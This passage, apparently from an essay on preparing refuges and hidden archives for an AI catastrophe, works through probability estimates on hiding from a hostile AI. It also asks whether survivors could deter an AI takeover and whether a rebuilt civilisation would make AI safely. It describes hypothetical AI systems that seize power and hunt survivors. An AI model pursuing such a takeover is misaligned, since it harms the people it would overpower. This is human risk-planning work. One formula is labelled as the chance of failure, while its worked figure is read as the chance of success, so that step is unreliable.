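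Some measures help if an opponent is still active but do harm in an ordinary collapse. Suppose that hiding an archive raises its chance of reaching survivors from 5% to 25% if an opponent is active, because the opponent would probably destroy a public one. In an ordinary collapse, hiding it lowers the chance from 50% to 45%. If *s* is the share of collapses that leave an active opponent, hiding the archive is worthwhile when 20*s* > 5(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above 20%.

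The 2026 panel gives a rough idea of whether *s* could be that high. Its median expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. If half of those AI catastrophes left the AI active, *s* would be about a third in the rapid case, which is above the threshold, and about 15% in the slow case, which is below it. This estimate excludes human opponents and assumes that catastrophes and collapses have similar causes.

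Planners can avoid much of this uncertainty by leaving the public archive where it is and adding hidden copies. This requires paper and some organising, and people recovering from an ordinary collapse can still use the public archive. A permanently staffed secret refuge is much harder to justify, because it would cost far more and most of its advantages over a good public shelter matter only if someone is searching for the refuge.

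### Could being hard to kill prevent an attack?

The example above assumes that preparations change only *e*. But if an opponent knew that many people would survive and eventually rebuild, it might decide an attack wasn't worth making, which would lower *c* too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they haven't considered this kind of interaction between layers.

A contributor to the forum discussion *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* argues that being harmless won't save people living under an AI that has already taken over, and that they have to be useful to it or "more costly to kill than the resources you will divert" from its goals. A village of 200 might farm 100 hectares, which is a small gain for months of searching through forest. The search might be worthwhile for an AI that planned to mine the whole region.

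Preparing for this case is most likely to deter an AI from attempting a takeover if the AI is unsure of winning. Such an AI has to consider what happens if the attack fails, and a population that can fight on without a power grid or central government makes failure more likely. An omnicidal cult that welcomes its own death would be harder to deter, and a superintelligence confident of finding all survivors would have no reason to fear them.

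Preparations could also have the opposite effect. An AI might attack survivors because they could one day overthrow it, and training them to rebuild in secret would give it more reason to attack. It might also wait until it had more robots and a better way to search, and then do more damage. In the worked example, preparing reduces *p* for the middling opponent from 0.5% to 0.4%. If it also reduced *c* by a tenth, *p* would fall to 0.36%. If it instead provoked the opponent and raised *c* from 5% to 6.25%, *p* would return to 0.5%.

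Deterrence also requires the opponent to know that the refuges exist. Planners could announce how many they had built without giving locations, but an opponent might not believe them, and the announcement would give it a reason to search for them. Because so little is known about how an AI would react, possible deterrence is a weak reason to build refuges that would otherwise not be worth the money.

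### How much would a recovered civilisation be worth?

Beckstead accepts that refuges would save few lives for the money. The case for building them depends mainly on the generations who could live after a recovery, so it matters whether those generations would be likely to last. One informal estimate puts the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95% even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people, but the estimate doesn't account for an opponent that keeps attacking.

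A civilisation that regained today's technology would again be able to build advanced AI, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Let *r* be the chance that it suffers an existential catastrophe while passing through this dangerous period, and *q* the chance that, if it avoids one, it collapses and has to start again. If both stay the same on every attempt, the chance that it eventually fails is

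*r* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*q*).

If *r* is 20% and *q* is 10%, civilization has about a 78% chance of eventually reaching safety. If both are 50%, the chance is one third.

An AI catastrophe is also evidence about *r*. Suppose people initially think that making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of failure, or hard, with a 90% chance. The overall chance of failure is then 50%. One failure raises the probability that the problem is hard to 90%, so a recovered civilisation that tried again in the same way would have an 82% chance of failing and an 18% chance of succeeding.

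People whose grandparents hid from a hostile AI would probably be much more cautious about building AI, and some might refuse to build it at all. But they could also have worse governments and fewer resources than the world has now. Most AI safety research exists only in digital form, and much of the practical skill belongs to a small number of people who might not survive.

If the second attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding and a prevented catastrophe counts at its full value, the threshold in the worked example falls from 2% to about 0.4%. Preparing is then the better use of the next sum only if spending it on prevention would cut *c* by less than that. If survivors' caution raised their chance to 80%, the threshold would be about 1.7%. A short account on paper of how the first AI was built and what went wrong would cost very little to add to an archive, and it could improve those odds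 more than another year's supply of grain.
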